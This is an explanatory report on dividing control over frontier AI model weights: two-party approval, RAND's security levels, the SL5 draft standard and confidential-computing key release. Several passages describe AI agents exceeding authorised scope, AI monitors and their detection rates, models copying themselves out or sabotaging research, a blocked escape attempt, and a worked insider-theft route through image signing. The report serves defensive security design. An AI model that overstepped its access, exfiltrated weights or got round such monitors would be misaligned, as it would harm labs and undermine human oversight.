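OpenAI described its arrangement in a June 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, which is more than two years old and may not describe current practice. Researchers and developers requested access through an internal service, AccessManager, which sent each request to the approvers specified by policy. Access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one party. Permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set time unless renewed. The research network allowed outgoing traffic only to a list of approved destinations, a default that Anthropic lists among its results from 2026. OpenAI also kept credentials in a key management service that released them only to authorised people and programs. These are the users of a key, a separate role from its custodian.

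Google's best-known control is Binary Authorization for Borg, a code check in the system that starts and manages programs across Google's data centres. It can block a program from starting unless someone other than the author has reviewed and approved its code. Where such a check is enforced, an administrator could not carry out the swap described in the first section, replacing the serving software with a version that copies the weights, unless a colleague approved the code.

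Google uses multi-party authorisation for sensitive administrative actions, meaning that a second person must approve an action before it runs. In *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), Heather Adkins and other Google engineers point out that the people involved usually all work on computers managed by the same central team, so an attacker who controls those computers can both make a request and approve it. This weakness applies to every laboratory discussed here. The engineers' remedy is to have the second person approve on a separate kind of device.

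Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the closest counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The first version, published in May 2024, included a security level at which nobody outside the core research team could access raw weights alone, apart from rotating exceptions. The 2025 versions instead recommend levels from RAND's scale for models with particular dangerous capabilities. This gives laboratories more flexibility, but outsiders learn less about who approves what.

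The table compares the rules as each company has described them. Google's column covers its production systems in general, so it isn't directly comparable to the other two.

| | Anthropic (2025–26) | OpenAI (2024) | Google (general systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who requests | Any employee who needs the weights | Researchers and developers, through AccessManager | An engineer deploying code or taking a sensitive action |
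| Who approves | A second employee; whether from another function is not disclosed | More than one party, under a set policy | A second engineer |
| How long approval lasts | A limited period; length not disclosed | Until a set expiry, unless renewed | Each new version of the code needs its own review |
| Who or what checks | Automated log monitoring, outside auditors, penetration testers | Internal and outside teams that simulate attacks | An automatic check before the program starts |

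The table has no row for control of the keys, because Anthropic doesn't disclose it and the OpenAI and Google controls above concern requests and code. A laboratory could fill that gap without helping a thief much by stating only that the people who can change access to the wrapping key have no accounts on the machines that store or serve the model.

### When an AI agent makes the request

All these rules assume that a person requests access and another person decides whether to grant it. But AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, now do much of the work inside these companies, often with nobody watching each step.

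An agent can't touch a physical security key, so it can access weights only through its own automated account, set up in advance, or through the session of an employee who has already received approval. The second route is a bigger problem for two-party control because the approver judged what the employee planned to do, but the agent then acts with the employee's permission until it expires.

This matters because agents sometimes go beyond their instructions. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did so very rarely, but slightly more often than its predecessor. For example, it used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. Anthropic and other organisations reported several more serious cases during 2026 in which agents acted outside their authorised scope.

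The natural fix is to apply least privilege by giving each agent its own identity and less access than the employee who started it. An employee's permission to use weights wouldn't pass to an agent unless the request named the agent and its task. The log would then also show whether the employee or the agent had read the file. Anthropic has moved some way towards this by making its internal services verify one another's identity before they communicate. It hasn't disclosed whether an agent can inherit an approval given under two-party control.

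By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". If an AI can be an insider, then under the 2025 definition an agent with a standing account on a system that processes weights would be a sophisticated insider, and therefore out of scope.

### Can two instances of one model be two parties?

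Anthropic also uses AI in approvals. By August 2026, it had automated the review that infrastructure code changes go through before they take effect. It uses Claude models to monitor its agents' actions, and the results are the best public evidence of how well an AI reviewer performs.

In the arrangement that Anthropic described in February 2026, a supervisor running on Claude Opus 4.5 examined at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a human researcher read the summaries and about 20 of the full transcripts. Anthropic tested only the supervisor, not the filtering or the human review. The supervisor caught 91% of the subtle attacks in one set of 187 artificial transcripts, all 37 attacks in a second set and 98% of 46 in a third.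 These are good results, but older and weaker Claude models had helped to produce some of the transcripts, so the tests don't show how the supervisor would do against the best attempt of a model as capable as itself.

Human reviewers, the alternative to AI reviewers, have not done especially well. Anthropic's coding agent normally asks the user before it runs an unfamiliar command. Anthropic found that this check appears weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop reading closely. Most users let the agent apply its code changes without asking. Later in the year, Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed correct automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. Some evidence therefore supports the earlier objection about approval fatigue, at least for frequent and mostly harmless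 requests. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it is probably the only reviewer that will read everything at these volumes.

If one instance of Claude makes a request, another instance does not necessarily count as the second party. Two-party control works because the two people are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each lets a certain kind of harmful action through 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 of cases, or one in 400. If their failures are correlated, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the individual failure rate and ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, that chance is about 4%, so the second check removes only about a fifth of the risk. These figures are invented, but two instances of one model have the same weights, so they share blind spots and the effects of any tampering during training. A text that deceives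 one has a good chance of deceiving the other.

Two instances can still have different instructions, permissions and information. A second instance that sees only the proposed command, and not the misleading web page that prompted it, may well refuse it. It will also catch many ordinary mistakes. Two people who sit next to each other and owe each other favours are hardly independent either.

Employees can refuse a request, report a colleague, and lose their jobs for approving a theft, but two instances of Claude may both answer to whoever started them. If one of an engineer's agents requests the weights and another approves, one person controls both steps. Exporting weights or changing who controls a key should therefore require two accountable people, whatever software helps them decide. Another company's model would be a more independent adviser than a second instance of Claude, but it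 still couldn't replace one of the two people.

AI reviewers are better suited to vetoing requests than to approving them, because a wrongly blocked request delays someone by an hour while they ask a human, but a wrongly approved one may let the weights be stolen. Anthropic already uses a classifier this way in its internal tests of pre-release models. When the classifier detects an apparent attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

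Anyone who can edit an AI reviewer's instructions or switch it off can bypass its veto. At xAI, one person changed what Grok told the public by editing a few sentences of its instructions. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its agents in August 2026 did not cover all their activity and was simple to disable. Changes to the reviewer's instructions, model or coverage therefore belong on the short list of actions that need a second person, and the engineers whose agents it reviews should not approve them.

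## Two benchmarks: RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe their controls in their own terms, so it is hard to tell whose weights are safer. RAND's 2024 report offers a common scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to one of five categories of attacker. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the laboratories, has since drafted requirements for the top level. RAND intended its levels to inform security teams' decisions and describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

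### From attackers to levels

RAND sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort. OC3 includes criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers routine operations by the leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 of them a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND put employees in the same category as crime syndicates because it judged that a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

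RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights. Most are familiar to security teams, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. A few work through people, including bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. Experts scored each category of attacker from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. RAND placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters. On eight methods, only state hackers scored above 1, so defences against those methods first appear at SL4 or SL5.

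The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, and only two specialised in insider threats. The experts agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but their estimates for bribery, extortion and similar methods varied widely. The levels are therefore better evidence of what experienced people would do than of which security measures work.

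### Where a second person first appears

Each level includes everything required at the levels below it. The table shows what RAND adds at each level that bears on dividing control.

| Level | People with access | Approval by more than one person | Insider programme | Keys and confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | None | None | Encrypted weights, on a best-effort basis |
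| SL2 | The whole relevant development team, using hardware security keys | None | General security training and monitoring software | All keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | At most 100 people with limited-output access, 50 with direct access in isolation, and 20 able to make copies | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several, including an executive, for each full copy | Background checks for everyone; screening every six months for people with access | Keys on machines that run nothing less secure |
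| SL4 | As SL3 | A wait of at least 24 hours on changes to the code that handles weights; no one or two people can reach the machines without further approval | A programme comparable to the one for US nuclear weapons staff | Confidential computing: the processor generates the key and keeps it |
| SL5 | As SL3, but nobody works on the system alone | Several people for anything that leaves the isolated network | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for staff with access | No way to recover a lost key |

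At SL2, a single developer can still copy the weights. RAND leaves insiders out of that level's threat model but acknowledges that they are "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level".

Separation of people begins at SL3. Two people must approve changes to sensitive code, which is dual control. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this rule, for example by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. SL3 also requires security staff to review sensitive actions before anyone carries them out. This is separation of duties, because the reviewer has a different job from the requester.

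The 24-hour wait at SL4 closes a gap in the two-person rule. An attacker who has taken over two employees' laptops could propose a malicious change from one and approve it from the other overnight. A day's wait gives other people time to see the change and block it. Google's engineers proposed addressing the same weakness by making the second person approve on a different kind of device, and a laboratory could use both measures.

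RAND doesn't specify who should control the keys. At the higher levels, it aims to make them inaccessible to everyone. With confidential computing, as RAND describes it, the key exists only inside a protected part of the processor, which runs only code that the laboratory has audited and signed. A custodian then holds nothing that could decrypt the weights. But the power to approve code becomes more important, because anyone who can get a malicious program signed can use it to decrypt the weights. A laboratory that adopts this design still has to decide who signs code, and requiring two people from different functions would be a sensible minimum.

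The SL5 ban on key recovery is more questionable. If a laboratory loses a key, it loses the data that key protects. RAND considers only theft, so it doesn't weigh this loss against the benefit. A laboratory could reduce the risk by keeping several copies of the weights under different keys, since the rule forbids a second way to decrypt the same copy but allows additional copies.

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's caps look like a compromise, and the smallest, 20 people, applies to the most dangerous permission. RAND's main suggestion for easing the conflict is to redefine access.

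### Interfaces that resist copying

From SL3 upwards, nobody may read a copy of the weights directly, because anyone who can read the file can copy it. Authorised staff must work through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND offers several designs for this interface, which give researchers different amounts of freedom.

The most restrictive design offers only a few functions, which the security team has checked. A person using the model sends and receives text. A researcher doing fine-tuning gets two more functions, which allow experiments with training without revealing the weights. One runs data through the model and returns the final layer's outputs. The other takes gradients for that layer (the corrections that training calculates) and returns the gradients for the inputs.

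The security team has to consider what a function reveals over many calls, as well as in one. If a function returns a single weight by its position, a thief can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model. A function that lets the researcher choose any loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) has the same flaw.

Researchers who need to run their own code can do so on a server that lets very little data out. RAND's example is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 285 years. However, a thief doesn't need the whole file, because models still work decently with each weight rounded to four bits, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises laboratories to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the file, which cuts the time to about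 28 years or less.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes, while an outsider who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two months. So the quota is a good defence against a lone insider, but the laboratory also needs a combined limit far below 50 gigabytes a month.

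For work that needs unrestricted use of the weights, RAND proposes a computer with no outside connections in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. This limits what researchers can carry out to what they remember or write down. RAND considers the approach promising but expensive and hard to scale.

An honest approver who misjudges a developer does much less harm if the developer works through one of these interfaces and never receives the file. An approval rule alone can't limit the harm in this way. The administrator who maintains the interface is still a risk, so RAND also requires two people for changes to the interface's code.

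The main drawback is that much of the popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research (the study of how a model internally produces its outputs) requires full access to the weights. A laboratory would have to rewrite this software or use it in the isolated room. RAND's experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and severely disruptive. Anthropic has since introduced such limits, which suggests that the disruption is at least tolerable.

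### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) address the most capable attackers on RAND's scale. They assume an operation comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. They posted their draft, version 0.1 dated March 2026, as a paper in May. The web edition (2026), updated on 4 June, has 43 controls in ten families. Each control is an entry from NIST's catalogue with added guidance for AI laboratories.

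The draft deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chips and staff vetting. The aim is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer appear in the acknowledgements, which does not mean they endorse the draft.

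Unlike RAND's report, the SL5 standard covers alteration and loss of the weights as well as theft, and it protects research code and the models' inputs and outputs. But it is designed mainly for a narrower case, a laboratory whose models do much of its AI research and are therefore worth more inside the company than as a product. Such a laboratory can cut its models off from the internet. RAND also wanted to protect models that serve customers, and its SL5 design for them relied on a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights themselves and run the model. RAND knew of no existing device that could do this. The task force's draft standard avoids the problem by leaving public services out of its protected network.

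That network has no external connections. Within it, Weight Enclaves contain the models that need the most protection and every system that reads their weights. Each enclave occupies a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers must go out on encrypted physical media. People can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs.

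The laboratory also assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for "custodians" of weights, whose duties may or may not include keys. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. People at SenL-4 and SenL-5 also have interviews, as do their referees. The obligations increase with each level. Staff at SenL-3 report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions on what they do after they leave.

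The laboratory rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. RAND's SL3 requires more frequent screening, every six months, for anyone with access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues may accept longer intervals because they also require continuous monitoring, which is intensive at SenL-5.

### Which role each control binds

The standard does not divide staff into developers, administrators and key custodians, so the last column below is an inference from what each control prevents.

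| Control | Requirement | Role most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation, AC-3(2) | Two people for critical operations on protected models; a SenL-5 custodian must be one of them for operations on weights | Custodian, and anyone who needs the custodian's approval |
| Authorised software, CM-7(5) | Only tested and signed code in an enclave | Developer; also an administrator who wants to replace the serving software |
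| Exfiltration limits, SC-7(10) | A hardware limit on outgoing data | Developer and administrator |
| Unescorted access, PE-2(3) | Two authorised people present at all times; continuous escort for anyone below SenL-5 | Administrator |
| Hardware separation, SC-49 | AI chips that block the host machine from reading their memory | Administrator |
| Key storage, SC-28(3) | Keys in a secure part of the chip that the host cannot read | Administrator |
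| Screening and agreements, PS-3 and PS-6 | Rescreening, and obligations that increase with the sensitivity level | All three, with the strictest terms for custodians |

The controls on administrators are the biggest advance over what laboratories have disclosed. A chip that blocks the host from reading its memory would stop an administrator from copying the weights out of a running machine, but current chips do not fully meet this requirement.

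The dual authorisation rule doesn't guarantee separation of duties. Duties are separated if a developer makes a request and a custodian approves it, but two custodians from the same team would also satisfy the rule. AC-5, NIST's control on separation of duties, isn't among the 43 controls. It may well apply anyway, since Thiergart and colleagues expect laboratories to adopt most controls from existing high-security baselines, but the draft adds no guidance on how to apply it to weights.

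The draft also allows the rule to be enforced through either split knowledge of a cryptographic secret or an approval workflow in software. The workflow is weaker because an administrator who controls it might be able to fake an approval, but can't fake a share of a secret that someone else holds.

A bigger problem is how many people would need SenL-5. All hardware on the protected network, and every place from which people use it, must be inside a "Red Zone", a shielded area built to US government rules for handling secret intelligence. Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Read literally, the rule requires a researcher in an ordinary project office to have either a custodian's clearance or a custodian escorting them all day. A laboratory would probably respond by giving SenL-5 to hundreds of people. The top level would then include developers, administrators and custodians,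 so it could no longer be used to determine who may do what.

The SL5 Task Force may have noticed this problem. What appears to be a later wording of its screening control refers to people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, a much smaller group. A laboratory could also solve the problem itself by requiring separate clearances for entering a building and for having authority over the weights.

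### The model as an insider

Thiergart and colleagues describe AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the laboratory as "a distinct form of insider threat". A model might do this because it has developed aims its makers didn't intend, or because an attacker has tampered with it. Version 0.1 has no controls specifically for this threat, because the defences against it substantially overlap with those against hostile states.

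That reasoning is sound for copying. A hardware limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or a model sends it. The rule on signed code also helps. A protected model can write experiments and run them, but only on confined machines outside the enclave, so it can't run its own code beside its own weights. This is close to separation of duties for a model, with people controlling what runs near the weights.

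The overlap is much weaker for sabotage. A subtle error in an experiment takes almost no bandwidth. The standard also lets code run outside the enclaves without full human review, because automated research would otherwise be too slow. Confinement limits the damage this code can do to other systems, but doesn't reveal that a result is wrong.

The staff controls don't carry over to models either. The laboratory assigns sensitivity levels to jobs, and interviews and travel reports don't apply to software. The draft doesn't specify what level an AI agent should have when it acts for a SenL-5 employee, or whether an agent could be one of the two authorisers. NIST's dual authorisation text requires "two authorized individuals", which presumably means people, but a laboratory under time pressure might interpret it to include agents. The next version should settle this explicitly.

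### The price in research speed

RAND's experts disagreed more about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Their opinions ranged from the view that SL3 is enough against every attacker to the view that nothing seriously hinders the most capable states. The most controversial measures were those that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

The SL5 draft contains several trade-offs between security and research speed. An interpretability researcher today might try 30 small variations on an experiment in an afternoon. If each variation has to pass testing and signing, the same work could take weeks. Laboratories can reduce the delay by approving flexible tools in advance, but a more flexible tool can be misused in more ways.

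Training across several sites may become impossible, because enclaves can't connect to each other directly by network and training normally requires machines to exchange large amounts of data continually. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites exchanging gradients once a day on physical media. They list the security of long-distance connections as an open question and welcome evidence that might change the requirement.

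Staffing also adds to the cost. If people work in a Red Zone around the clock, keeping two authorised people there takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten full-time employees for each site. This is a modest cost for a company that spends billions on computing, but people whom the laboratory can trust and who are willing to accept such close monitoring are scarce.

A laboratory that adopts all of this while its competitors don't will probably fall behind them, at least for a time. That is a good reason to prepare the buildings and chips now and postpone the most disruptive rules until a model warrants them, which is roughly what the task force proposes. But a laboratory may recognise the need too late, and six months is a long time if someone is already trying to steal the model.

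### Can a company vet its own staff?

Thiergart and colleagues call their sensitivity levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but say it is an open question whether that is strong enough. A company can use only records it may lawfully obtain, so it can't check a candidate against intelligence files. They also note that laws in California and Illinois may not allow the monitoring their draft requires. They haven't settled how to screen people from other countries to the same standard, a serious gap for laboratories that recruit worldwide.

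A laboratory can meet the SL5 Task Force's screening control in two ways. It can partner with the government and use the government's powers to investigate people, or it can use the private levels. The task force considers the first option stronger, but it depends on the government's participation and possibly on new laws. RAND had already concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

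Government vetting would help, but it isn't a substitute for dividing control. RAND's references include the FBI's accounts of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. Both held clearances and went undetected for years. Colleagues can sometimes notice what a background check misses. In a US Department of Defense study cited by RAND, people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases that led to convictions for taking data. So requiring two people to act together is probably worth more than another round of interviews. Thiergart and colleagues similarly argue that dual authorisation matters more because private vetting is limited.

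Under the draft, the people responsible for security also judge their own work, because the company's chief security officer or a site security manager certifies that the secure buildings meet the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. An outside assessor would be better, even without government accreditation.

### How far the laboratories have got

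RAND did not grade individual laboratories. In 2024, many of its experts understood that organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time. In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) described the task force's goal as giving US laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. The March 2026 draft's target of 2028 or 2029 is consistent with that goal or slightly later.

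In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. He warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If he is right, the levels will offer less protection over time, because a defence designed to stop criminals in 2024 may not stop criminals using a 2026 model.

RAND's SL3 covers insiders, including disgruntled employees with access to the weights. Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 does not cover such employees, so a laboratory can meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said that no frontier developer met the standard for defending against such employees in August 2026. If so, no laboratory had fully reached SL3 by then, although some may have adopted individual measures from SL4. This is Anthropic's judgement of itself and its competitors, not an independent audit.

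## Confidential computing: running a model without being able to read it

An administrator of an ordinary serving machine can read the model in its memory, no matter who is allowed to hold the keys. Confidential computing tries to prevent this in hardware. The processor encrypts a protected program's memory and blocks everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from reading it. The processor also signs an attestation, which is a statement of what software is running in the protected memory. A remote key service can check the attestation before it sends a key.

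NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, describes how confidential computing divides control in a reference architecture (a recommended design for others to adapt) last updated in June 2026. The design lets a laboratory run a proprietary model on a customer's own machines. NVIDIA explains that laboratories usually protect their models by serving them from the cloud, but many companies want to process their data on machines they control. Protecting the model is harder there than in a laboratory's own data centre, because the administrator works for the customer, who might want to copy the model without paying for it.

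### Who controls what in NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control among seven parties.

| Party | Controls | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights and their encryption, the contents of the software image, the policy for releasing the key | The customer's systems, stored data and operating logs |
| Data owner | Which data may enter, who may use the service, how long records last | Readable weights, keys, the model's internals |
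| Platform operator | Physical machines, firmware, storage, networks, starting and monitoring the service | Readable weights, keys, decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Tools that start the image, measure it and collect attestations | Live model keys, unless it also runs the key service as a trusted party |
| Application developer | The program that users see, its handling of prompts and its access rules | Keys or readable weights |
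| Key-release authority | The list of acceptable software, the checking rules, the key service's settings | Administering the host or virtual machines, by default |
| End user | Their own prompts and files | The model's internals, any administrative control |

The platform operator is the infrastructure administrator, the key-release authority is the key custodian, and model developers work for the model provider. The row for the key-release authority contains almost exactly the statement that the people who control key release do not administer the machines. Laboratories have not published this statement about their own keys. The words "by default" weaken the row's statement, since a customer could presumably change the default.

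NVIDIA lists the release policy under both the model provider and the key-release authority, explaining that the provider defines the policy and the authority implements it. A laboratory still has to decide who can change the policy in the live system. That permission is probably the most dangerous in the design.

### How the key reaches the model

An ordinary key service gives a program the key if the program's account has permission. With confidential computing, the program must also prove that it is the approved software running on approved hardware. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure, outlined below.

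1. The model provider builds and signs a software image, which contains the operating system and the program that will run the model. It encrypts the weights, writes the release policy, and loads the key and the policy into a key service.
2. The platform operator sets up the firmware and starts the image as a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read. The operator also puts the GPU into its protected mode.
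3. A verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number for one use. Software in the image collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU, tied to that number. The evidence includes measurements of the image, which are hashes: short fingerprints that change if the software changes.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values. It rejects unexpected software or firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates. The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old attestation.
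5. The key service confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular), describes one way to protect the model's data key in transit. The protected program creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The key service encrypts the data key with that public key. Only the program that produced the attestation can decrypt it, so an administrator who records all the traffic cannot recover the data key.

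The image must also keep people out once it is running. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* disables remote login and the administrator's command line inside the virtual machine. It also requires someone to register the image's hash before the service releases a production key.

### What changes for the three roles

Confidential computing takes the most power away from the infrastructure administrator. Under NVIDIA's threat model, people who run the host, storage or network should not be able to read the weights from disk or memory, or attach debugging tools to the running model. If an administrator replaces the serving software with a version that copies the weights, its hash no longer matches the expected one and the key service withholds the key. Confidential computing helps against copying and alteration, but it does not prevent the third harm, making the model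 unusable, because the administrator can still switch the machine off, cut its network connection or refuse to start it.

The custodian decides in advance which software may have the key, and the service applies that decision every time, so the custodian no longer judges individual requests. But a mistake in the policy repeats every time the software starts, and each release of the key looks normal in the log.

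The custodian also has to update the policy regularly, removing old images from the approved list as carefully as it adds new ones. If a laboratory retires an image because of a security flaw but leaves it on the list, an attacker can start the old image, exploit the flaw and read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack (an enclave is a protected environment).

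For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to load the weights. If a person makes that connection, the custodian again decides at the time of use whether to allow it. This would suit an internal research model that starts a few times a month, but it would work poorly for a public product, because a machine that crashed at night could not reload the weights until someone was available to connect the key service.

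Developers who write code for the image gain power because their code handles the decrypted weights. NVIDIA states that its design does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider or vulnerable code inside a genuine one. Even an accidental bug can be enough for a dishonest administrator to exploit, because all traffic to the protected program passes through the host, where the administrator can repeatedly send malformed data to trigger the bug.

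### When one person signs the image and edits the policy

Suppose one engineer at a laboratory can both sign images and edit the release policy. The engineer changes the serving program to send the decrypted weights to an outside address, builds and signs the new image, and adds its hash to the approved list. When the image starts, the processor correctly attests that it is running. The verifier finds the hash on the list, and the key service releases the key. Every check succeeds because the engineer could add the altered software to the approved list.

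If the policy doesn't restrict which machines can request the key, the engineer could use a rented server with the right processor instead of the laboratory's own serving machines, where someone might notice the traffic. The engineer would also need the encrypted file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it acceptable to store that file with less protection than the running model, so quite a few employees may be able to fetch it.

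Giving the two duties to different people isn't sufficient by itself. If the policy accepts any image that carries the laboratory's signature, the person who signs images can steal the weights without help. Listing exact hashes fixes that, but the policy editor can still add a rule that releases the key to a machine with no protection. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, whoever may edit the decryption policy can technically decrypt the model, just as AWS's key administrators can grant themselves permission to decrypt.

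A safer arrangement needs three rules:

- The key service releases the key only to an image that has a valid signature and is also on the list of approved hashes.
- The people who sign images cannot edit the list, and the people who edit the list cannot sign.
- The service rejects any change to the policy, including a change to these rules, unless a second person from a different function approves it.

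Under these rules, theft through the image requires at least two people, but the rules don't ensure that anyone has read the code. A custodian who receives a hash and a request to approve it can confirm only that the two match. The custodian therefore needs a report from a reviewer who didn't write the code, and a way to confirm that the image was built from that code.

In NVIDIA's procedure, the model provider both builds the image and defines the policy. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* assigns operation of the key-release service to other parties. This arrangement is reasonable for NVIDIA's purpose, which is to protect the provider from its customer. But a laboratory's own employees are also a threat, so the laboratory has to assign signing and policy editing to different members of its staff.

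### Where the key service runs

The administrator of the key service can undermine all of this, so its location matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places.

The easiest place to keep the decryption keys is the cloud company's own key service, in an account that belongs to the laboratory. The cloud company can then reach both the encrypted weights and the service that unlocks them, and so can anyone who takes over the account. A second option is a machine that the laboratory controls elsewhere. The cloud company then has no control over the keys, but the laboratory has to build a secure key service, protect the connection to it, and check attestations correctly, none of which is easy.

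The third option is to run the key service in a protected environment too, so the key never exists outside one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. This option is the hardest to build, because some current protected machines have no permanent storage for a key. A service can keep the key in its encrypted memory, but then it has to stay running, and a power cut could presumably destroy the only copy.

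In NVIDIA's procedure, the provider loads its keys into an "on-prem KMS", apparently a key service on the customer's premises. If the customer's staff administer that service, the customer has the encrypted weights and at least indirect control of the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the guarantee breaks if anyone but the model's owner controls the service and only software rules protect it. A laboratory that adopts NVIDIA's design would do well to insist that its own staff or an independent company run the key service, wherever it is located.

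### Who can check the running software

An attestation proves that a machine is running software with a particular hash, but someone still has to inspect the code behind that hash to check that it is harmless.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the parties inspect each other's work. The image is only a general program for loading and running models and contains no secrets, so its owners can show it to others. The laboratory and the cloud company can own the code jointly, or they can publish it so that customers can read it too. Even if everyone can read the code, a party that builds the final program alone could add something during the build. The paper's first solution is a reproducible build, which produces an identical program each time, so each party can build the program itself and compare the results. The alternatives are to analyse the finished program or to use one that a trusted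 third party has already checked.

Reproducible builds would also help within one laboratory. A custodian's team could rebuild the image from the reviewed code and compare hashes before adding the image to the list. It would still rely on the image team to write good code, but it would not have to trust that team to build the image from the reviewed code. Anthropic has not said that it does this with Claude; its announcement presented confidential inference as technology it was researching and building.

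NVIDIA asks for less, saying that the parties usually don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code and can rely on signed images, measurements and agreed rules. For high-assurance deployments, it says they may need source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds. A deployment that holds a frontier model's weights surely counts as high-assurance.

Apple went further by letting outsiders check the software its servers run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. They are designed to keep users' data, rather than the model's weights, from everyone else, including Apple's staff. Apple records the measurements of all the software in a public log that nobody can alter without detection, and publishes the software within 90 days. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers that attest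 to software in the log, so a server running a secret version would receive no data. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reported that Apple later released a security guide and tools for researchers.

Outsiders can inspect Apple's software but can't block a release, because only Apple approves them. A harmful release might run for weeks before anyone outside could examine it. The log would still preserve the evidence, which should discourage an insider who expects to stay at the company.

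A laboratory could copy this part of the design without publishing anything. It could keep a permanent internal log of every image the policy has accepted, and have the key service refuse any image that isn't in the log. Security staff who neither sign images nor edit the policy would read the new entries. The dishonest engineer described above could still add a malicious image but couldn't hide that it had existed.

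Apple's design also excludes emergency access to user data. Its servers have no remote command line, even for staff fixing an outage. Staff can restart or replace a broken server because it holds nothing that Apple needs to recover. The same is true of a machine that serves a model, since the encrypted weights exist elsewhere. Emergency access to a serving machine's memory is therefore hard to justify.

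In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. Google now runs some of the machines, but Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires evidence that rests on at least two independent makers. This is roughly dual control applied to hardware, since an attacker who can forge one maker's evidence still has to forge the other's. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview period, so some were not yet in place at the announcement.

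### Attacks on the hardware

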